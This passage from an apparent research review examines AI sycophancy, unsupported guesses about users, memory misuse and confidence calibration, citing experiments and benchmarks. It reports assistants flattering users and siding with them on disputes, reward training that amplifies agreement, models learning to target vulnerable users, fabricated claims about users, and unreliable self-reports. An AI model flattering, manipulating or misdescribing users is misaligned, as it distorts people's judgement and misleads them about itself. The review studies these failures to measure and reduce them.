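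They had also chosen ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, so nobody knows how many participants were in the wrong. But participants were assigned to an assistant at random, so the two groups' conflicts were alike on average. One group still ended up a point surer that they were right, so at least one of the assistants must have led people away from the truth. The experiment can't show whether it was the flattering assistant, the accusing one or both. The evidence that the flattering assistant misled people is stronger for the imagined disputes, where readers had already judged against the poster.

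### Wanting agreement and wanting an honest opinion

If someone asks for an honest opinion and mistakes agreement for one, that doesn't show that they want agreement. Some participants in the live experiment seem to have made this mistake. In their written impressions, 7% of those who talked to the agreeable assistant said, without being asked, that it was objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports a similar result from three other experiments, in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

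People seem to like agreement less when they notice it. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They grew sceptical when the chatbot shifted its opinion toward theirs and also complimented them, but often found it more authentic when it shifted its opinion without the compliments. If people simply wanted agreement, noticing it shouldn't have put them off. A system trained on their approval could learn to hide its agreement better, and this would look like an improvement in the ratings.

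In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 participants each pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean-language article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that commercial models endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable assistant in their study did.

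Neither result shows which chatbot people wanted. One was more enjoyable, but the other left people feeling they had learned more. Similarly, readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the celebrity scandal but felt better off for reading about their finances. Hall and Hart's experiment covered a single conversation, and as Lee points out, it measured whether people felt they had learned something, not whether they made better decisions.

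*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Most people chose the sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Feeling understood is a reasonable thing to want, but after three weeks people were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, which they probably hadn't considered when they chose.

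### The older explanation and the data behind it

Before these experiments, researchers had suggested that assistants flatter people because people reward flattery. The usual source for this claim is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), whose first author later led the study of Claude conversations. They found sycophancy in five assistants. Human raters, and the models trained to predict their choices, were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a persuasive flattering answer over a correct one. Training an assistant to score well with those models sometimes made it less truthful.

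Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used three public datasets in which people had compared answers from language models. A grading model scored how agreeable each answer was, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the researchers' check, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

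| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

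The preference for agreement is weak. Even excluding ties, people chose the less agreeable answer about 41% of the time in the first two datasets and 48% of the time in the third. A system that assumed people want the more agreeable answer would often be wrong about their immediate choices, even leaving aside what they would want on reflection.

Some of the preference for agreement is also sensible. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate.

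That conclusion fits some of their results better than others. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was −2.3 points in Community Alignment and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, the largest of any category they report in detail. Some categories contain little more than a hundred comparisons. If this is one of them, the margin of error would be around 13 points either way, and the preference would still be clear. Cheng and colleagues studied much the same situations, and Chatbot Arena's raters were real users judging answers for themselves. So for assistants that give personal advice, the exception matters more than the overall averages suggest.

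### How both findings can hold

The experiments and the preference data measured different things. Cheng and colleagues had people with something at stake rate an assistant that either always or never took their side. The datasets contain ordinary pairs of answers, and in many pairs both answers agree with the user to the same degree. A crowdworker who imagines having written a question also has less reason to enjoy being told they were right.

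The two sets of results are also closer than their summaries suggest. In the live experiment, people rated the agreeable assistant's quality 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one's, and the published margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who used the agreeable assistant would give a higher rating than a random person who used the disapproving one about 59% of the time. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was also the more agreeable one 59% of the time, leaving out ties. The measures differ, since the first compares different people's ratings and the second compares one person's choices, but both suggest a modest preference for agreement. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a separate paper led by Cheng also found only small differences in four preference datasets.

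The effect on people's judgement was larger. By the same calculation, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the agreeable assistant would feel more in the right about 67% of the time. Flattery can therefore change what people believe about themselves even if they only slightly prefer it.

Training can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose two answers are equally good in every other way and raters prefer the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Under the standard formula for reward models, its score will be higher by

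ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of choosing one answer over another by e^(score difference / β). If the model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the agreeable answer become about 38 to 1. The trained model would then give that answer 97% of the time, as if nearly all the raters wanted agreement, although they were divided. Even the slight preference for agreement in Community Alignment, 52.5% excluding ties, would become 73%.

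The reward model may also overgeneralize. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. They didn't train a model on these datasets, so this is only a plausible explanation. It fits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. But the effect isn't inevitable, since using one of Anthropic's reward models to choose answers did not make disempowering replies more common.

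Averages can also hide the people most at risk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

### Agreement that no user asked for

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that judges answers against a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for good qualities can reward agreement by accident. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a model write the rubrics without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged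 them.

For each value, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases and the second group in 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew throughout, so training amplified the tendency.

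A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasising these values added only about two points to an already high rate. The values were chosen to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. The experiment shows that this kind of accident is possible but not how common it is. When it does happen, the assistant's agreement reflects the wording of a rubric and isn't evidence of what users want.

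Information about a particular user may also make an assistant agree more. The same team gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, each tailored to an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

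A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from simply adding a description. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered agreement by about 1.5 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by roughly two points, even when the conversation was a different person's. The profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation came between it and the message.

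The models may have used the profile to guess what the person would like to hear. Or the profile may have made the person's claims more believable, as when someone described as a keen gardener makes a claim about soil. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it measured only what the models wrote, not how sure they were about the user. The profiles were also accurate, while an assistant's memory of a real user may not be.

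Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% where the user seemed open to it. A system would behave this way if it treated resistance to disagreement as a request for agreement. The preference data give some support to that as a guess about what users will approve of, because people favoured validating answers more strongly in conversations of this kind. But someone who resists correction may need it more than most, and their approval can't show whether they would later be glad to have been corrected.

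### When agreement is what a person wants

Some people have good reasons to want agreement, even on reflection. Someone who has spent months deciding to leave a partner may want help wording a letter, without further debate. Someone who blames herself for everything may be helped by hearing that she did nothing wrong, particularly if it's true. Lee adds that a chatbot that starts by arguing with a person who needs comfort can be cruel even if it is accurate. Popular comments on a forum for assigning blame are also a doubtful standard for how a friend should talk.

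An assistant can comfort a user, however, by acknowledging that a quarrel was painful, without declaring that the user was right about it. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable assistant went beyond comfort by taking the user's side on the facts of the dispute. The question is harder when a person knowingly prefers reassurance to the truth, perhaps on the night before an operation. An assistant that overrode that wish would also be guessing what the person really wants.

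Any single default will therefore be wrong for someone, and developers can change the current one. Lee describes simulated conversations with eight models in which an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. By asking the user, an assistant could often learn whether to follow such an instruction in a given conversation.

To test whether people, on reflection, want agreement, researchers would need to start before the conversation. They would ask each person whether they wanted comfort, practical help or a frank opinion, and whether they would want to be told if they were in the wrong. They would then randomly assign people to an agreeable assistant or to a candid one that agreed or disagreed depending on the case. They would also need independent judges who had heard both sides of the dispute to decide who was right, because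 otherwise they couldn't tell whether the assistant's agreement was warranted.

Afterwards, people should see both assistants' answers and choose between them, first without labels and then knowing which assistant had been told to agree. If they still chose that assistant, it would be much better evidence that they want agreement than any thumbs-up.

The researchers would also need to return weeks later to find out what people did and how it went, since these conversations can have serious results. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Asking people how it went wouldn't be enough, because someone the assistant had wrongly convinced might still be grateful. Their answers from before the conversation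 and the other person's account would help to reveal such cases.

The same experiment could test whether the assistant is overconfident. Before replying, the assistant would estimate the chance that the user would still endorse an agreeable answer a month later. The researchers would record this estimate but choose at random whether the user received an agreeable answer. Suppose the assistant estimated an 80% chance for each of 500 users who then received agreeable answers, and only 250 still endorsed them a month later. It would have been overconfident by 30 percentage points about those users, even if all 500 had given the answer a thumbs-up on the day.

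## Benchmarks: does an assistant know what it is guessing about a user?

Researchers can already run part of such an experiment on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests given to many models under the same conditions. They can ask an assistant which of its claims about a user are guesses and check the answer, which is rarely possible with a live product. However, the users in these tests are usually invented.

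### Three facts and six tasks

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark that measures over-inference using 150 invented users. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the assistant sees only three facts of the kind people mention in passing. One user is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. Fifty users fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them (one is a kindergarten teacher who deadlifts 500 pounds), and fifty do neither.

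The assistant uses only the three facts to write a dating profile, plan a weekend trip, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home and say what stresses the user most. The same model then lists every claim it made about the user in each answer and gives each claim one of four labels. A separate judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also lists and labels the claims.

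| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | The climber enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | Someone who watched anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | A generalisation about a group | A software engineer's apartment is modern and functional |
| Fabricated | Nothing supports it | The climber wants a partner with a passion for adventure |

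The last two labels count as over-inference. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the judge labeled an average of 41.6% of claims as over-inference, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Only about a quarter of the claims restated something the user had said. The rate varied more by task than by model: it was 27% for gifts and 58% for descriptions of the home.

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The judge slightly undercounted over-inference. The person thought 14 of the 100 claims the judge had labelled reasonable had no proper support, and accepted only six of the 200 it had labelled stereotyped or fabricated. If the same proportions hold for all the claims, the average over-inference rate is closer to 45%.

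### Why a self-report can be useful and misleading at once

The models' own labels are the closest thing in MirageBench to a measure of confidence, because labeling a claim reasonable implies confidence in it. The table compares the two sets of labels for half of the models.

| Model | Over-inference according to the model | According to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
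| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models with the lowest self-reported over-inference tended to show the most over-inference. The rank correlation across all 12 models was −0.60 (p = 0.044). But when Sun and colleagues recalculated it on random resamples of the models, the 95% interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no true relationship. Much of the result also depends on two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation is about −0.33, which could easily be chance with ten models. Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and the safer conclusion is that self-reports don't help in choosing between models.

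The figures also don't show general overconfidence. On average, the models reported 40.1% over-inference, close to the 41.6% the judge found. Three models reported far less than the judge found, and six reported at least six percentage points more.

Within a single model, the self-reports were more useful. Their AUROC for picking out answers with an above-median rate of over-inference, according to the judge, ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 across the 12 models (0.5 is chance). Eight models reached at least 0.75.

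The two results are compatible because each model seems to have its own standard for what counts as reasonable. Suppose a lenient assistant and a strict one each choose a gift and describe a home:

| | Judge: gift | Judge: home | Self-report: gift | Self-report: home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient assistant | 35% | 65% | 5% | 20% |
| Strict assistant | 25% | 45% | 40% | 70% |

Both assistants correctly rate the description of the home as worse. But comparing the assistants by their self-reports would favor the one that rates itself more leniently, which over-infers more on both tasks. A developer could use one model's self-reports to decide which of its answers to check, after learning how those self-reports relate to its actual over-inference.

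Even a model's ranking of its own answers may be weaker evidence than it looks. Describing a home always takes more invention than choosing a gift, so a model could score fairly well by reporting more guesswork in all its descriptions of homes. The test also ranks whole answers rather than individual claims, because the model and the judge often extracted different claims.

When asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts and explain each inference, the models made errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. They over-inferred far more when writing a dating profile, which suggests that they can stick to the evidence when that is the task.

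### Over-inference and overconfidence

Some of the tasks leave an assistant little choice but to guess. Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from only a job, a hobby and a cat, and the models had instructions to "be specific and personalized". A letter of recommendation that mentioned only rock climbing and spilled coffee would be useless. An assistant can invent details for the letter without treating them as true, though a user may not realise how much is invented.

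The labels also don't account for hedging. Sun and colleagues quote one stereotype that a software engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern design. This guess goes beyond the evidence, but it wouldn't be overconfident if such guesses were right as often as "probably" implies.

A guess counts as over-inference even if it turns out to be true. This is reasonable for a test of honesty about evidence, because the assistant had no way to know whether the guess was true, but it means that 41.6% isn't an error rate. The judge separately compared the claims with the users' full profiles, and the figure doesn't include those comparisons.

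Over-inference was more common for users who fit a stereotype (44.8%) than for those who defied one (37.0%), probably because a model has fewer clichés to draw on when the facts about a user are unusual. The benchmark counts errors about both groups equally, although a cliché does more harm to someone it doesn't fit.

Language models wrote 72 of the 150 personas, 70 came from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote the other eight. No persona can object to a guess or say what it would have wanted instead. MirageBench therefore measures unsupported claims about who a user is. Those claims may lead to wrong guesses about what the user wants, but they are a different kind of error.

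Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot on memory, with only two personas, in which a model updated its notes on a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and it dropped only 0.4% of them per round. Some of this growth was built in, because the instructions said to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. But no model removed an inference because of a contradiction, even though the instructions allowed it. GPT-5.5 had recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. If larger tests found the same, it would be clearer evidence of overconfidence than the over-inference rate, because the model kept inferences after users had contradicted them.

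### When a true memory leads to a wrong guess

An assistant can also misjudge a user by relying on something the user did say. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that remembers the preference may recommend fast tracks.

In the RPEval benchmark, models must decide whether a remembered preference should be ignored, inform part of the answer or determine all of it. When the right choice was to ignore a single preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the instructions told the models to consider whether the memory applied.

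Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the evidence is thin. They tested only four models, and the smallest did worst, although it did best when the models had to ignore three to eight preferences at once. In that test it got every preference right in 12% of cases, while GPT-5 never did. The four models come from three developers and differ in too many ways to show that capability is the cause.

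The proposed remedy is to consider why the user phrased the request as they did. Suppose the assistant's memory suggests a 70% chance that the user wants rhythmic music. If people who want calm audio are 20 times as likely to mention sleep as people who want rhythmic music, then the chance that this user wants rhythmic music falls to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 20) ≈ 10%.

The paper's method ranks possible intentions instead of calculating exact probabilities, but the same principle applies. A memory is evidence about what the user wants now, and the request is usually stronger evidence.

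*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant memories, agreeing too readily and giving similar answers to different questions. Its 1,700 items are based on long conversations by 20 speakers. Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%.

Part of this drop was inevitable, since an assistant with no memories can't bring up irrelevant ones. Comparing the memory systems with one another is more informative. When paired with GPT-4o-mini, a system called MemOS answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval of stored text. On OP-Bench, where higher is better, MemOS scored 42 and simple retrieval scored 56. A developer who tested only recall would have chosen the system that misused memories more, though across all the systems, better recall didn't always come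 with more misuse.

A more recent benchmark, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It gave 13 models user profiles and past conversations that didn't help answer the question. On average, irrelevant personalization, narrowing of options and sycophancy worsened by 42% to 62%. Like OP-Bench, this test deliberately gives models tempting but useless information, so it measures the harm personal information can do without weighing it against the benefits.

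### How memory can remove doubt

The MIST benchmark tests how remembering a user's mistaken opinion affects an assistant's answers. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morals and an assistant responds. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly without any context.

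On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from Mem0, a popular memory system. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Mem0 had reduced each moral conversation to one or two short notes, mostly about what the user believed, and left out the assistant's objections. Whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's opinion made almost no difference to the switching rate, but the rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced switching from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model also did slightly better on a separate recall test.

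Bensal and colleagues studied beliefs, but a memory system could treat preferences the same way. A user might say, "I suppose I like spicy food, though it never agrees with me," and the note might read "likes spicy food". An assistant using that note to plan dinner would have no record of the user's doubt. In the study, correct notes were as influential as incorrect ones, so the benefits and the harm come from the same tendency to rely on whatever the notes contain.

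### Do people want their memories used?

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people extracted personal details and recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. They compared pairs of answers to their questions, one written with access to the personal details and one without.

| Instructions to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
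|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

These are stated preferences, and they cover only questions where the memories had substantially changed the answer. On such questions, having more information about a user gave the models no clear advantage, and pressing them to use it made the results worse.

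Automatic evaluators favored answers with memories more than people did. On pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 acting as a judge chose it 67% of the time and a reward model chose it 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched people's choices 58% of the time and the reward model 53%, but always picking the answer without memories would have matched them 55% of the time. An assistant trained with either evaluator would probably learn to use personal details more than people want.

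### Firm scores where people disagree

Reward models and AI judges also have difficulty when people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where annotators disagreed about which answer was better. These disagreements were often about length, layout, personal taste or whether the assistant should have refused, so more careful annotators would still have them.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a long answer to a short one. A reward model can represent this with a small difference in scores. But if the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, the training data look the same as if everyone preferred the long one, and the model learns a larger difference.

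The usual calibration test can miss overconfidence about individual users when it counts the majority's choice as correct. Suppose 60% of users prefer the long answer and a judge is 95% confident in it. The judge appears slightly underconfident on the test, but its confidence is 35 points too high for a randomly chosen user. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) therefore measures error against the opinion of a randomly drawn annotator instead of a single "correct" label.

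Even a correct estimate of the 60% wouldn't show what any one person wants, because it is a single forecast for everyone and so has the same weakness as the flat feed's forecast. *PEBS* (2026) makes the related point that when people use rating scales differently, a reward model that pools their ratings fits an average rater who may not exist.

Available measurements suggest that automatic scores match human ratings least well where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings of 500 pairs of answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.43 over all pairs and 0.25 over the 60% with the most disagreement. Some decline is expected, because there is less of a pattern to match when people disagree. A low correlation also doesn't show that the scores were overconfident.

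*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained small judge models to predict how people's preferences were split, which worked better than asking the models to state their confidence. The version built on Gemma-2-9B still made large errors. Its mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 28 percentage points between the predicted and actual shares.

### Confidence about a particular person

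*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how certain a model is when it judges what an individual would prefer. It gave a model a description of a person and asked it to choose which of two answers that person would prefer and estimate its certainty. The idea was that the model would be less certain when the description had too little information to settle the question.

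Later work has tested confidence against the choices of real people. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) comes closest to this report's question. It had two language models predict whether users would like or dislike comments written in Luxembourgish, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers. Both models were overconfident, and a simple statistical method was more accurate and better calibrated than either.

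The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Giving the models a longer record of a user's past behaviour made them more accurate and less confident. They were therefore most confident about the users they knew least about, whereas deference requires the opposite. Training on the task considerably reduced the calibration error and widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. The models had only 3 and 8 billion parameters. A like is also a behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether users were glad to have seen the comments.

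*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had more encouraging results with a small predictor trained on people's choices. It scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length and whether the personal assumptions are justified. It was right about 72.8% of 291 clear preferences, all from people it hadn't trained on. Ranking its predictions by confidence and dividing them into quarters gives these accuracies, calculated from the published figures:

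| Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most confident quarter | 89% |
| Second quarter | 79% |
| Third quarter | 61% |
| Least confident quarter | 63% |

This is good discrimination, at least in the top half, but it doesn't test calibration.

People's inconsistency limits how confident any system should be. When ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that a person picks each answer in a pair with a fixed probability, independently each time, even a system with those exact probabilities would predict at most 80% of choices correctly on average. A system that assigned 95% confidence to every prediction would therefore be overconfident, however much information it had about the user.

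Stated confidence seems less informative than these predictions. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked language models to recommend items from a catalogue and tested whether the items were in it, which is much easier to check than whether someone wants them. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, although accuracy varied enormously between catalogues. Each model tended to state about the same confidence throughout, so whether it was overconfident or underconfident depended mostly on how hard the catalogue was.

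*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that every test should make clear whether it measures a model's internal probabilities, its stated confidence or its behaviour. The results above come from different measures, so they can't be combined into a single conclusion about how overconfident assistants are about their users.

### Comparison with factual questions

Researchers know far more about models' confidence on questions with definite answers than about their confidence in guesses about users. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

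One test resembles guessing about a user. Given only a person's sex and minimum age, a model predicts when that person will die and states how likely the prediction is to be within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the correct probability. For predictions within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, they were underconfident, with average confidence of 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%. Models trained to reason step by step did much better overall. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and the correct figure was 54.2%.

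A model can make well-calibrated guesses about an individual from group statistics, at least when the statistics are well known. Life tables provide such statistics for lifespan, but there is no equivalent for whether a software engineer would like a chalk bag. If assistants' confidence about preferences also falls too little as the guesses get harder, they will be most overconfident about new and unusual users. The Luxembourgish results fit that pattern for new users.

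Models may also be too confident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question and a possible answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own, and their calibration was worse. GPT-5.2 showed a similar but smaller bias.

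The training that turns a language model into an assistant worsened calibration more than this framing did. Average calibration error, measured from the models' answer probabilities, was about 6 percentage points before that training and 22 points afterwards in the usual chat format.

This bias could affect MirageBench, where each model checked work identified as its own. It can't be the main influence, since half the models assessed their own work more harshly than the judge did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied only questions with objective answers. To test whether the bias extends to guesses about people, researchers could have models check the same claims twice, once presented as their own and once as someone else's.

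### From benchmarks to products

The rates in these benchmarks may not match those in daily use. MirageBench tests the start of a relationship, when an assistant has three facts about the user, and it tests models without the safeguards or memory controls of a finished product. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested. Several tests also use questions chosen because memory is likely to cause problems.

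Some of the evidence is closer to real products. Bensal and colleagues used the memory companies' paid services with their default settings, and most reviewers found the study's invented conversations at least partly realistic. Feng and colleagues included failures from a large commercial assistant, and their method fixed about 80% of them. Those cases show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory but not how often, because the developers had collected only failures. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used their own memories and questions, but the researchers chose which memories the models received.

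The finding most likely to carry over beyond the benchmarks is that assistants tend to use personal information where it doesn't help, because it appears in invented cases, real users' judgements and failures from a working product. The evidence on confidence is weaker, since the best of it comes from small models predicting likes and from a predictor that no assistant is known to use.

A developer could collect better evidence by recording its assistant's confidence in each inference about a user, then asking users whether a random sample of the inferences about them were true and whether they wanted the assistant to act on them. The two answers could differ, since someone may be a vegetarian and still not want only vegetarian options every time they ask about restaurants.

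## Do deployed systems ask, and do they heed correction?

Deference requires an assistant to act on its uncertainty by asking people what they want, and to change course when they object. The evidence on asking comes mostly from prototypes and benchmarks, while the evidence on correction comes mostly from feeds, which have long had buttons for rejecting a recommendation.

### Act, ask or keep quiet

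*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, describes a method for deciding when a computer should interrupt its user. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. The values below are invented to show how the method works.

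| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average and asking is worth 0.9p − 0.1. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below about 11%, act when it is above about 82%, and ask in between. Suppose the correct figure is 60% but the program estimates it at 90%. It will act, which is worth 0.2, when asking would have been worth 0.44.

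Horvitz also took into account that a badly timed offer could disrupt people. LookOut waited longer to interrupt when a message was long, so that people could finish reading it.

A year earlier, *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) had described a more ambitious prototype that used people's actions and typed questions to infer what they were trying to do in an office program and whether they would welcome help. It led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, best known for its animated paperclip, but much of the research didn't reach the product. The Assistant used Lumière's probabilistic methods to interpret typed questions, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and did not calculate whether an interruption was worth making. Simpler rules determined when the character appeared with a tip.

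The paperclip's reputation for pestering people is poor evidence against Horvitz's method, because Microsoft left out the part meant to prevent pestering. Since the full version was never released to the public, the paperclip isn't evidence for the method either.

### Do language-model agents ask?

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents (assistants that carry out tasks over many steps) notice when a request is incomplete. The agents worked in simulations of an online shop and a household. Matsnev removed details, such as a product's colour or where to put a mug, from half of the requests. An agent could ask for clarification at any point, and if its request was incomplete, it then received the full version.

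Matsnev tested five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on the tasks under three sets of instructions. In the first, the agent was told to give a confidence score with each action. In the second, it was also shown its earlier scores. The third, Matsnev's own method, added a separate score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request was, and the agent was told to ask for clarification if this score reached 0.5.

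The table shows averages across the five models, calculated from the published results. The F1 score is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. The last row shows what an agent would score if it asked every time.

| Instructions | F1 in the shop | F1 in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each action | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Same, with earlier scores shown | 0.21 | 0.50 |
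| Separate score for incomplete requests | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Ask every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate score clearly helped, but in the shop the agents still had a lower F1 than an agent that always asked. F1 doesn't count correct decisions not to ask, so it favors constant asking. Accuracy does count them, and always asking would score about 50%. Matsnev's method averaged 68% in the household and 49% in the shop. Judging by the published figures, GPT-5.1 asked questions on roughly a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests and a quarter of the complete ones, possibly because a complete request lists more requirements and so looks harder to satisfy.

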